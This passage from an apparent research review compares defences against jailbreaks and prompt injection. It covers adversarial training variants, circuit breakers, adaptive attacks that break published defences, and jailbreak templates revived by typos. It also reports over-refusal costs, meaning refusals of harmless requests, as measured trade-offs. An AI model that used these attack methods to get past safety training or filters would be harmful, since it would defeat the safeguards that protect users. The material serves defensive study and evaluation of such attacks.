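Refusal training alone stopped most of the optimised strings but made PAIR slightly more successful. Adding the search cut PAIR's success rate to 3.3% but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about two and a half points. The search changed both embeddings and deeper activations, so the Llama-3 results don't show how much the deeper changes contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge counted may have been false alarms. Training with the search needed nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as much.

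*MixAT* (2025) trains on both text attacks and continuous changes to embeddings. It argues that earlier methods relied either on the fast embedding changes alone or on a small number of slow text attacks, and that each left gaps the other could fill.

### Why changes to embeddings protect against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why CAT works. They study a much simpler system, a transformer with linear attention that receives *N* worked examples of a linear rule and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, the adversary may move each example's embedding by up to *ε*. At test time, an attacker may move the last *M* examples themselves, before the system embeds them, by up to *ρ*. Fu and Wang prove that the trained system's error under attack is at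 most of the order of

(1 + *Mρ*²/*N*²) · Σ*σ*ᵢ⁴ / (*σ*ₘᵢₙ⁴ + *ε*⁴), plus a constant,

where the *σ*ᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger *ε* in training makes the fraction smaller, so practice against bigger changes to embeddings lowers the ceiling on what changes to the raw input can do.

A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the constant remains however large *ε* becomes. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained system's prediction, a very large *ε* also pushes every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays the same, which corresponds to a chatbot that refuses everything. The attacker in this theory can change numbers only by a limited amount, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who rephrases the whole request.

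The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values are both bad for robustness, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize their spread. They measured usefulness by how often a judging model rated the model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model. On Vicuna-7B, CAT reduced that rate from 76.9% to 36.7%. Adding the penalty raised it to 65.1%, with slightly weaker protection. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 91.0% for the original model, 15.8% after CAT and 29.1% after CAT with the penalty. On Llama-3.1 8B, the rate was lower with the penalty (29.7%) than with CAT alone (45.7%).

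It is doubtful that the penalty caused the gains. The new version also cut the weight on the adversarial part of the loss to a fifth of what it was in CAT, which might preserve usefulness on its own. Changing the strength of the penalty also made little difference. These experiments are better evidence of how much CAT can reduce everyday usefulness than of the penalty's benefit.

### Circuit breakers

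A related method changes the model's internal representations instead of searching for the worst inputs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that changes the activations a model produces on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original model's, while keeping its activations on harmless text about the same. If harmful answers depend on the original activations, this should work however a request is worded. However, the types of harmful text in the training set still affect which inputs trigger the change.

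Vega and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered the success rate of random alterations on Mistral-7B by an average of 55.9 percentage points, although Mistral had no explicit safety training. The protection is weaker against repeated attempts. In a later test on Llama-3 8B, described below, 1,000 random alterations per request got past circuit breakers on 56% of requests but never got past CAT. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) also reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers by attacking the embeddings with no limit on the size of the changes. Schwinn, who had worked on CAT, adds that this result might not carry over to attackers who can only type text.

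### Distributional adversarial training

None of these methods deals directly with the possibility that the training requests themselves are too few and too uniform. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why adversarially trained models still fail on past-tense and translated requests. They write ℓ(*x*, *y*; *θ*) for the result of the inner maximum and distinguish two averages of it:

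- The population robust risk, *R*ₚₒₚ(*θ*), is the average of ℓ over all the prompts and harmful answers that occur in natural language.
- The empirical robust risk, *R*ₑₘₚ(*θ*), is the average of ℓ over the training set.

Adversarial training lowers the empirical risk, but it searches only the neighbourhood of each training prompt. A harmful request reworded as a past-tense question may lie outside all of these neighbourhoods, so the search would miss it. Hu and colleagues call such weaknesses data-specific, because models trained on similar text tend to share them. A GCG string is instead model-specific, because it is fitted to one model.

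Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second model to supply the missing prompts. An ordinary chatbot writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work backwards from an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can take a fixed answer and propose prompts that might have led to it. DAT has four steps:

1. Take a harmful answer's compliant opening for each of 100 requests from HarmBench's training set.
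2. Have the diffusion model propose 1,000 prompts for each.
3. Try these on the model that needs protection and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers.
4. Run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary ones.

The method therefore searches twice, once among whole prompts and once among small changes to their embeddings.

### What the bound guarantees

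Let *R*_diff be the risk when the prompts come from the diffusion model. Hu and colleagues prove that

|*R*ₚₒₚ(*θ*) − *R*_diff(*θ*)| ≤ 2*Md*,

if ℓ always lies between −*M* and *M*. Here *d* is the total variation distance between the natural prompts for a harmful answer and the generated ones, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of prompts, and it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

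Both risks average the same loss over the same harmful answers, but for each answer they use different distributions of prompts. If a quantity lies between −*M* and *M*, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2*M* times the distance between the distributions. Applying this to each answer and averaging over the answers proves the bound.

The strength of this guarantee depends on *d*, which Hu and colleagues don't measure. Even without the bound, two averages of a quantity between −*M* and *M* can differ by at most 2*M*, so with *d* = 0.9 the bound would rule out almost nothing. The bound also applies to everything the diffusion model might write, whereas DAT trains on the 16 most harmful prompts out of each 1,000, which is a different distribution. Attackers can also search for phrasings that are rare in natural language, and a model with a low population risk could still fail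 on those.

### DAT's results and what they cost

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded against Llama-3 8B. "Random edits" means sending up to 1,000 scrambled or misspelt copies of the request, and "repetition" means sending the unedited request 1,000 times. The last column shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered.

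| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repetition | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
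| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

With DAT, at least one attack worked on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

DAT also made the models refuse far more harmless questions. The share of safe questions answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama-3 8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. The other adversarial training methods caused similar drops. Circuit breakers did better, but their training data included XSTest. On the imagined traffic of 10,000 borderline harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, DAT on Llama-3 8B would add 1,960 wrong refusals and stop 64 determined attackers, or about 31 wrong refusals per attacker stopped. MixAT would add 2,040 wrong refusals and stop 23 attackers, or about 89 per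 attacker.

LAT did much worse on XSTest than on its developers' own test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Evidently, a model that passes one test of over-refusal can do badly on another.

In ablations, Hu and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. Training on diffusion prompts without CAT gave the best protection against other diffusion prompts but left the model open to random edits, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Training with CAT but no diffusion prompts left the model open to diffusion prompts instead. Raising the number of diffusion prompts for each harmful request from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

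The most relevant ablation compared training on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000 with training on the 16 least effective. At the same level of compliance with harmless questions, training on the effective prompts left 78% of requests unbroken by the diffusion attack, compared with 39% for the ineffective ones. Even a single effective prompt per request left 46% unbroken. All of these prompts came from the same generator, so the extra protection came from selecting prompts that made the model fail. This is the best evidence here that variety alone isn't enough and that training has to include a search for failures.

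### Does the test favour DAT?

Nearly all of DAT's advantage in the table comes from diffusion prompts, which are produced by the same kind of generator as its training data. Against GCG, PAIR, random edits and repetition, DAT is no better overall than CAT or MixAT. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, diffusion prompts alone broke exactly the same share of requests as all the attacks together.

The harmful requests in DAT's test came from a different collection than the training requests, so the model hadn't memorised the prompts. The diffusion attack also exposes a real weakness, since prompts that worked on Llama-3 8B transferred to five other models much more often than GCG strings or random edits did, and they varied more in meaning. But a generator tends to repeat certain phrasings, and a model trained on 1,600 of its most effective prompts may have learned some of them. Hu and colleagues use past-tense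 and translated requests to motivate DAT but don't test it on either.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover part of that gap in a later comparison, *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They trained their own versions of DAT and LAT and tested them on seven attacks, including translation into other languages and CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3 8B. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of the answers, apparently out of 100, and the last column shows the share of harmless but borderline prompts that the model refused.

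| Training | GCG | Other languages | Coding disguise | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.79 | 9.97 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| LAT | 4.54 | 4.21 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| DAT | 3.33 | 4.12 | 18.96 | 27.43% |
| Target-free method | 2.15 | 3.45 | 8.32 | 19.52% |

DAT was barely better than LAT against translation and coding disguises. These are average scores, whereas Hu and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of many attempts worked, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Still, one would expect a bigger difference if DAT had closed the gap between its training prompts and natural language in general. All three methods protected against other languages, although they based their searches only on English requests.

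### Searching for different kinds of failure

The search in LAT and CAT is narrow in another way. Both look for whatever change makes one prewritten harmful answer more likely, so they keep finding the same kind of failure. Chen and colleagues' target-free method uses no prewritten answer. It learns a set of directions *v*₁ … *v*ₖ to add to the activations at an early layer, and measures how each one shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over many harmful prompts. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the inner step maximises the nuclear norm of *C*, which is the sum of its singular values.

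Rewarding a high nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, favors shifts that are both large and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 if they point the same way (singular values √2 and 0) and 2 if they are at right angles (both singular values 1). The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts whichever direction is active, and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

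After this search, different directions led to different behaviour, including answers in other languages, role-play, code and direct compliance, though nobody had asked for any of these. The appearance of code may explain the large improvement on coding disguises. In a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, training with no adversary fitted the refusal examples fastest but left the model most vulnerable. Training with one direction aimed at a fixed answer helped somewhat. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions helped as much as training with all 512, so the number of adversarial changes seems to matter less than how much they differ.

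The low over-refusal result calls for more caution because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench and measured over-refusal on other prompts from the same collection. This may make their method look better than it is, much as the shared generator may do for DAT. The advantage also disappeared on Mistral-7B, where their method refused 4.15% of the test prompts and DAT refused 3.33%.

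### Are attack examples needed at all?

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) challenges the idea that training has to include attacks. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns to turn some of the model's attention heads up or down. For each chosen head, a small function of the head's current query produces a factor between one fifth and five, which multiplies the head's output. Training selects a fifth of the heads and learns their factors together. The method acts only while the model reads the prompt. It is consistent with Gautam and colleagues' finding that switching off the most important heads reduced compliance with harmful requests.

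Obidov and colleagues trained it on just 30 examples, half of them harmful, and tested five models on nine types of harmful prompt, mostly optimised strings. They compared a version whose harmful examples included jailbreaks with one whose harmful examples were all plain requests.

| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts answered | XSTest safe questions refused |
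|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |

The attack examples made almost no difference. After standard fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples, the model rejected about as many harmful prompts (96.14%) but answered only 24.64% of ordinary ones, so the small number of adjustable parameters may have kept AttentionSwitch from learning to refuse everything.

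This seems to conflict with DAT's ablation, where effective attack prompts protected the model twice as well as ineffective ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the strength of the tests, since a defence can look complete on an easy test and still have weaknesses that a harder one would find. In Obidov and colleagues' test, the undefended models already rejected about 71% of the prompts, and each prompt was tried only once. In DAT's test, the diffusion attack made about 1,000 attempts at each request and got an undefended model to comply with nearly all of them.

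Obidov and colleagues' own adaptive attacks support this explanation. When GCG and PAIR could work directly against the defended models, AttentionSwitch rejected 85.23% of attacks on average, compared with 79.45% for the next best method tested this way. Llama-3.1 8B with AttentionSwitch rejected over 98% of PAIR prompts in the fixed test but only 78.3% once PAIR could revise its prompts in response to that model. None of the nine prompt types was a change of tense or a simple misspelling, so it remains open whether plain examples would be enough for those changes.

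## Third view: image recognition shows that training alone will not be enough

AttentionSwitch looked weaker once attackers could adapt to it, and researchers who study image classifiers have watched one defence after another lose its protection the same way. They have known since 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can fool a classifier, and their best defence still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong in a standard test. Sceptics therefore expect that training will make language models' refusals more reliable, but that a determined attacker will keep finding requests that get through.

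Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Position*. An image attacker may change each pixel only slightly and succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label, so the problem is simple and well defined. Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade, and they think jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and measure. Their argument works only if the image problem is an easier version of the refusal problem, not just a different one.

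### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* to a picture *x* that would make a classifier *f* give a chosen wrong label *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

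with every pixel staying within its valid range. They couldn't solve this exactly, but an approximate search found a barely visible change for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, a leading classifier of the time labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberate changes reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, although the digits still looked almost normal. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The deliberate changes also caused errors in networks they weren't designed for. A very small network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for a slightly larger one, but made no errors on digits with somewhat stronger random noise.

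Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why deliberate changes to an image affect a model more than random ones. A linear model multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight, of average size *m*, and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by *ε* in the most damaging direction shifts the total by *εmn*. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about *εm*√*n* when the weights are similar in size. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the deliberate change therefore shifts the total about 28 times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

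Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their behavior is close enough to linear to explain their errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption, having found that a network behaves less linearly along the path to an adversarial example than along a random path. The explanation is at best incomplete, even though the attack based on it works.

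High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't prevent these failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce a classifier to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally does better than people.

### Training against small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Throughout training, they updated the alterations to the digits to target the current network, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks, trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits. This suggests that searching for failures works better than just adding variety, as DAT's ablation did for language models. But the attack used only one step, and researchers later developed stronger attacks.

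In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained networks against a stronger search, which takes several small steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Their training used the min-max objective from the previous section, with a simple definition of *T*(*x*). In the usual test on small pictures, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests as of July 2026.

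| Test | Maximum change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These models do far better than guessing, so adversarial training works to some extent. But it also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, much as safety training makes chatbots refuse harmless requests. The last column exaggerates this loss, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs than the robust ones. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

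The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, perhaps because progress has stalled or because researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models. On CIFAR-10, the record rose from about 71% in 2023 to 75% in 2024, so progress was slow but hadn't stopped.

### What more data and computation could achieve

Robust training may also need far more data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in *d* dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one can need on the order of √*d* examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 colour values, √*d* is about 55. Hu and colleagues cite this work as one reason adversarial training on a small set of harmful requests doesn't generalise well.

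The exact ratio applies only to that simple problem, but results with real pictures fit the same pattern. CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 500 million, most of them generated by other models, to reach 73.7% accuracy under attack.

They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, for generated pictures as good as real ones, it predicts the loss under attack as

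*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but *E* remains. The formula implies that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is roughly a billion times the computation their own best model needed.

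This forecast extends far beyond its data and assumes the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could reduce the compute needed. The forecast is still evidence that scaling up adversarial training alone would not soon solve the image problem.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong and recognised, on average, about 64% of them. Some attacks had turned the picture into a convincing image of something else or made it unrecognisable. If people could identify all the pictures that the network got right, overall human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

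After the team removed 727 pictures that no longer clearly showed the original object, the network scored 79.5% and the estimated score for people rose to 96.5%. The comparison favors people, because the attacks targeted only the network. Even so, the unclear pictures explain only part of the network's errors.

### Whether protection spreads to other changes

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with one type of distortion. The classifiers beat people on that type but did very badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Engstrom and colleagues showed that rotating and shifting a picture can also fool classifiers, including ones trained to resist small pixel changes.

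In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model, a classifier must give up some resistance to one kind of image change to gain resistance to another. Suppose a picture contains one strong clue to its label and thousands of faint ones. An attacker who can alter every pixel slightly can reverse the faint clues, so a classifier has to rely on the strong one to resist this attack. But it has to rely on the faint clues if the attacker can instead alter a few pixels a lot, because that is enough to reverse the strong one. In their experiments, networks trained against several attacks resisted each one less well than networks trained against that attack alone.

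More recent models still have this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten models. This is apparently the accuracy they lose when the attacker can choose between several ways of limiting the change.

The trade-off in the proof arises because no single clue survives both attacks. Surface changes to a request leave its meaning intact, so a model that relied on meaning could resist all of them. The proof therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot trained against misspellings must become worse at resisting past-tense questions. Training a model to rely on meaning is difficult, though, since refusals often seem to depend on wording.

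Adversarial training does sometimes protect against other kinds of change. RobustBench also tests classifiers on common corruptions, such as blur and noise, that aren't tailored to the model. Two networks trained against small adversarial changes labelled about 88% of corrupted pictures correctly. A network trained on random noise scored 85%, although the test includes that kind of noise. The noise-trained network was much smaller, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but adversarial training evidently didn't stop the other two from recognising most corrupted pictures.

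Broader training data has also helped. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web pictures already contain blur and compression faults, so models trained on them are familiar with most of the corruptions in an older standard test. They also report that recent models' scores on such tests are levelling off. The history of image recognition therefore partly supports the first view for accidental changes, but the sceptics' strongest evidence concerns changes that an attacker has searched for.

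### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many image defences looked stronger than they were because their developers had tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which hides the model's weak points without removing them. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

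In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Two defend against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. The table shows how often automated adaptive attacks succeeded.

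| Kind of defence | Defence | Threat | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions or markers | RPO | Jailbreak | 96–98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Training on attack examples | StruQ | Injection | 100% |
| Training on attack examples | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 96% |
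| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The defenses had looked much stronger against the older, ready-made attacks in the same benchmark. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of those attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The attack on circuit breakers used ordinary text, so it also settles Schwinn's doubt about whether someone who can only type could break them.

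People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A case counts as broken if any participant succeeds, so this doesn't mean that a typical user could break the defences.

The results don't show how much effort an attack takes, either. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They also warn against ranking the defences by these percentages, since they used different tests for different defences. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

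The results also don't rule out every kind of training. Nasr and colleagues conclude from the image literature that training on ready-made or weak attacks fails, but that training that searches for attacks as it runs gives meaningful protection against the kinds of change it searches for. This is stronger evidence against wider data than against adversarial training. They did not test CAT, LAT or DAT, although Data Sentinel, which used a min-max search to train its detector, also failed.

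### Text has no agreed distance

A limit on pixel changes keeps most altered pictures recognisable and gives training a definite range to search for the worst input. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, and researchers nearly always let the attacker write anything. This strengthens the sceptics' case, because researchers can't train a model against the worst input in a range that nobody can define.

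Attacks are also harder to find automatically in text than in images, and the best attacks on language models still often come from people. A low attack success rate on a language model may therefore mean only that the search was poor. The 75% on CIFAR-10 is fairly trustworthy by comparison, because automated attacks on images are strong.

Researchers could, however, study a narrower problem. One option Rando and colleagues mention is to limit how far an attacker may modify a sentence, which would suit surface changes well. Researchers could allow any change of tense and misspellings in up to 5% of the characters, then search the permitted rewordings as thoroughly as possible for failures. If adversarial training still left many, the comparison with images would look much stronger. If it left almost none, people who doubt that training is enough would have to argue that this success doesn't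 extend to attackers who can write anything.

### Harmless output instead of the right label

An image classifier has to give an altered picture the same label as the original. But a safety-trained chatbot, as Hu and colleagues note, only has to avoid harmful output, whatever the prompt. Many different answers would be acceptable, and the same short refusal would do for every harmful request. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think this makes jailbreaks an easier problem than altered images, because a model should not give instructions for making explosives in any context.

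They reply that people can express harmful knowledge in many ways, and can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. This is convincing for attacks spread over several questions, but less so for surface changes, since a misspelt or past-tense request still contains everything the model needs to recognise the harm. The model must also keep answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it has to draw a boundary between the two, and attackers can look for mistakes along it.

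The difference also affects how much the predicted 90% limit for images matters for language models. Part of that limit comes from pictures that no longer show the original object, because the test still counts any answer other than the old label as an error. A rewording can also lose its meaning, as when a metaphor obscures what a poem is asking for. But if the judge looks at the answer, a harmless reply to an obscure poem counts as safe. Language models' failure rate therefore need not level off at the same point as the error rate on pictures, or for the same reason.

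### A model can refuse when it is unsure

Classifiers on RobustBench must always choose a label, but a chatbot can decline or ask what the user means. A developer could make a model refuse almost anything that might concern biological weapons, and accept that some students won't get an answer. The image results therefore suggest that lowering the attack success rate on such a subject will mean refusing many harmless requests, as happened with DAT and other adversarial training methods, but they don't set a minimum for that rate.

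Refusing in doubtful cases works only if the model notices that a case is doubtful. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors meant to spot altered pictures so that image classifiers could decline to label them. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested on language models failed in much the same way. A very broad refusal rule should be harder to evade, but the model still has to recognise the subject when it is disguised.

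### Longer strings and stronger changes

In images, protection usually stops at the strongest changes used in training, whereas Vega and colleagues found that R2D2's protection faded only for strings shorter than those used in its training. Length doesn't measure the strength of a change to text the way pixel distance does for images, so this result doesn't show that robustness spreads further in text.

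If R2D2 just learned to react to gibberish, its protection didn't come from getting better at recognising harmful requests, so the finding doesn't refute the sceptics. It does show that research on image recognition is a poor guide to which untested changes a defence will cover. Developers therefore need to test milder changes as well as more extreme ones.

### Accidental and deliberate rewording

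An accidental misspelling in a request is much like blur in a photograph. Nobody chose either change to fool the model, and broad data has helped image models handle changes of this kind. Someone who tries twenty past-tense versions of a request and keeps the one that works is searching for a failure, though much less powerfully than the attacks used in RobustBench. Rando and colleagues make a similar distinction in response to the claim that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that models may be failing less often on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

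Broad pretraining doesn't help with refusals as directly as broad picture collections help classifiers. A blurred photograph of a dog can still have a caption that mentions a dog, so the model learns the right response to blurred pictures too. Past-tense sentences in a language model's pretraining data rarely come with refusals, so developers have to add the refusals themselves. The image results give some reason to expect that adding them will work for accidental rewordings.

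Attackers also have different access to image and language models. Image tests generally let them use the network's weights, which is realistic for open models. People who download an open language model can also retrain it. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers, and the company can watch their attempts and change its safeguards. That is why some people who doubt that training will be enough would rather detect new attacks quickly and block them outside the model. Rando and colleagues agree that layered safeguards have protected users, but they warn that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test properly.

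## Fourth view: block each new attack as a class, quickly and outside the model

Supporters of fast blocking agree with the sceptics that determined users will keep finding requests that get through. They would therefore put less effort into building a model that withstands every attack, and more into shortening how long each attack works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Rapid Response*. They point out that people publicly broke even circuit breakers within hours of release, and they ask how much a developer could block after seeing only a handful of successful attacks.

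Their proposal screens requests with an input classifier. A developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, which avoids the drop in science and mathematics performance that consistency training caused in some models. This approach suits companies that run their own chatbots, but it offers little protection for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

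### What single patches achieved

A fix for one attack can work well against that attack and do little against others. The usual example is GPT-4o, which almost always resisted optimised strings that often worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but still answered most harmful requests reworded in the past tense. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used strings fitted to Vicuna, so GPT-4o may have resisted them because it has less in common with Vicuna than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, even if OpenAI never patched anything.

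Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most were long templates to which a user adds a question. Five of the prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

A template can stay online after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested 55 widely shared templates on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted.

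| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions answered | With an average template | With the most effective template |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The templates worked about as well on the June version as on the March one, then mostly failed in November. By then, adding a template made the model much less likely, on average, to answer than asking the question plainly. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a template that no longer worked. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to react to the templates rather than to the harm in the questions. The share of plain questions that the model answered hardly changed, and it was high throughout because the list included requests for legal and financial advice.

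The fix was also easy to weaken. When Shen and colleagues put typing errors in 10% of the words of the most effective template, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Automatic paraphrases raised it to about 70%. On average, a template needed fewer than ten alterations before one beat its original rate. Three templates from smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version without any alteration. Supporters of fast blocking want fixes that arrive sooner than this one, which took months, and that cover more attacks.

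### From one example to a class

Rapid response turns one successful attack into a large training set:

1. Someone notices a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes many variants that use the same strategy to ask for other kinds of harm. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and they made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The developer mixes the variants with an equal number of harmless prompts and fine-tunes the input classifier on the mixture.
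4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

The second step is data augmentation, which supporters of wider training data also propose. Here, though, attackers reveal which examples are missing, so nobody has to guess in advance.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six strategies, using GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the same input classifier. For each strategy they also prepared a variant that was not in the classifier's training data.

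| Strategy | How the unseen variant differed |
|---|---|
| A second model revises the request until it works (PAIR) | Translated, misspelt or scrambled words |
| A writing or coding task contains the request | A different kind of task |
| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | One more instruction about the answer |
| Many examples of harmful answers precede the request | More examples |
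| The conversation escalates over several turns | Encoded or respelt messages |
| The request is in a cipher or code | A different code |

Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new requests that used the same strategies and more than 15 for the unseen variants.

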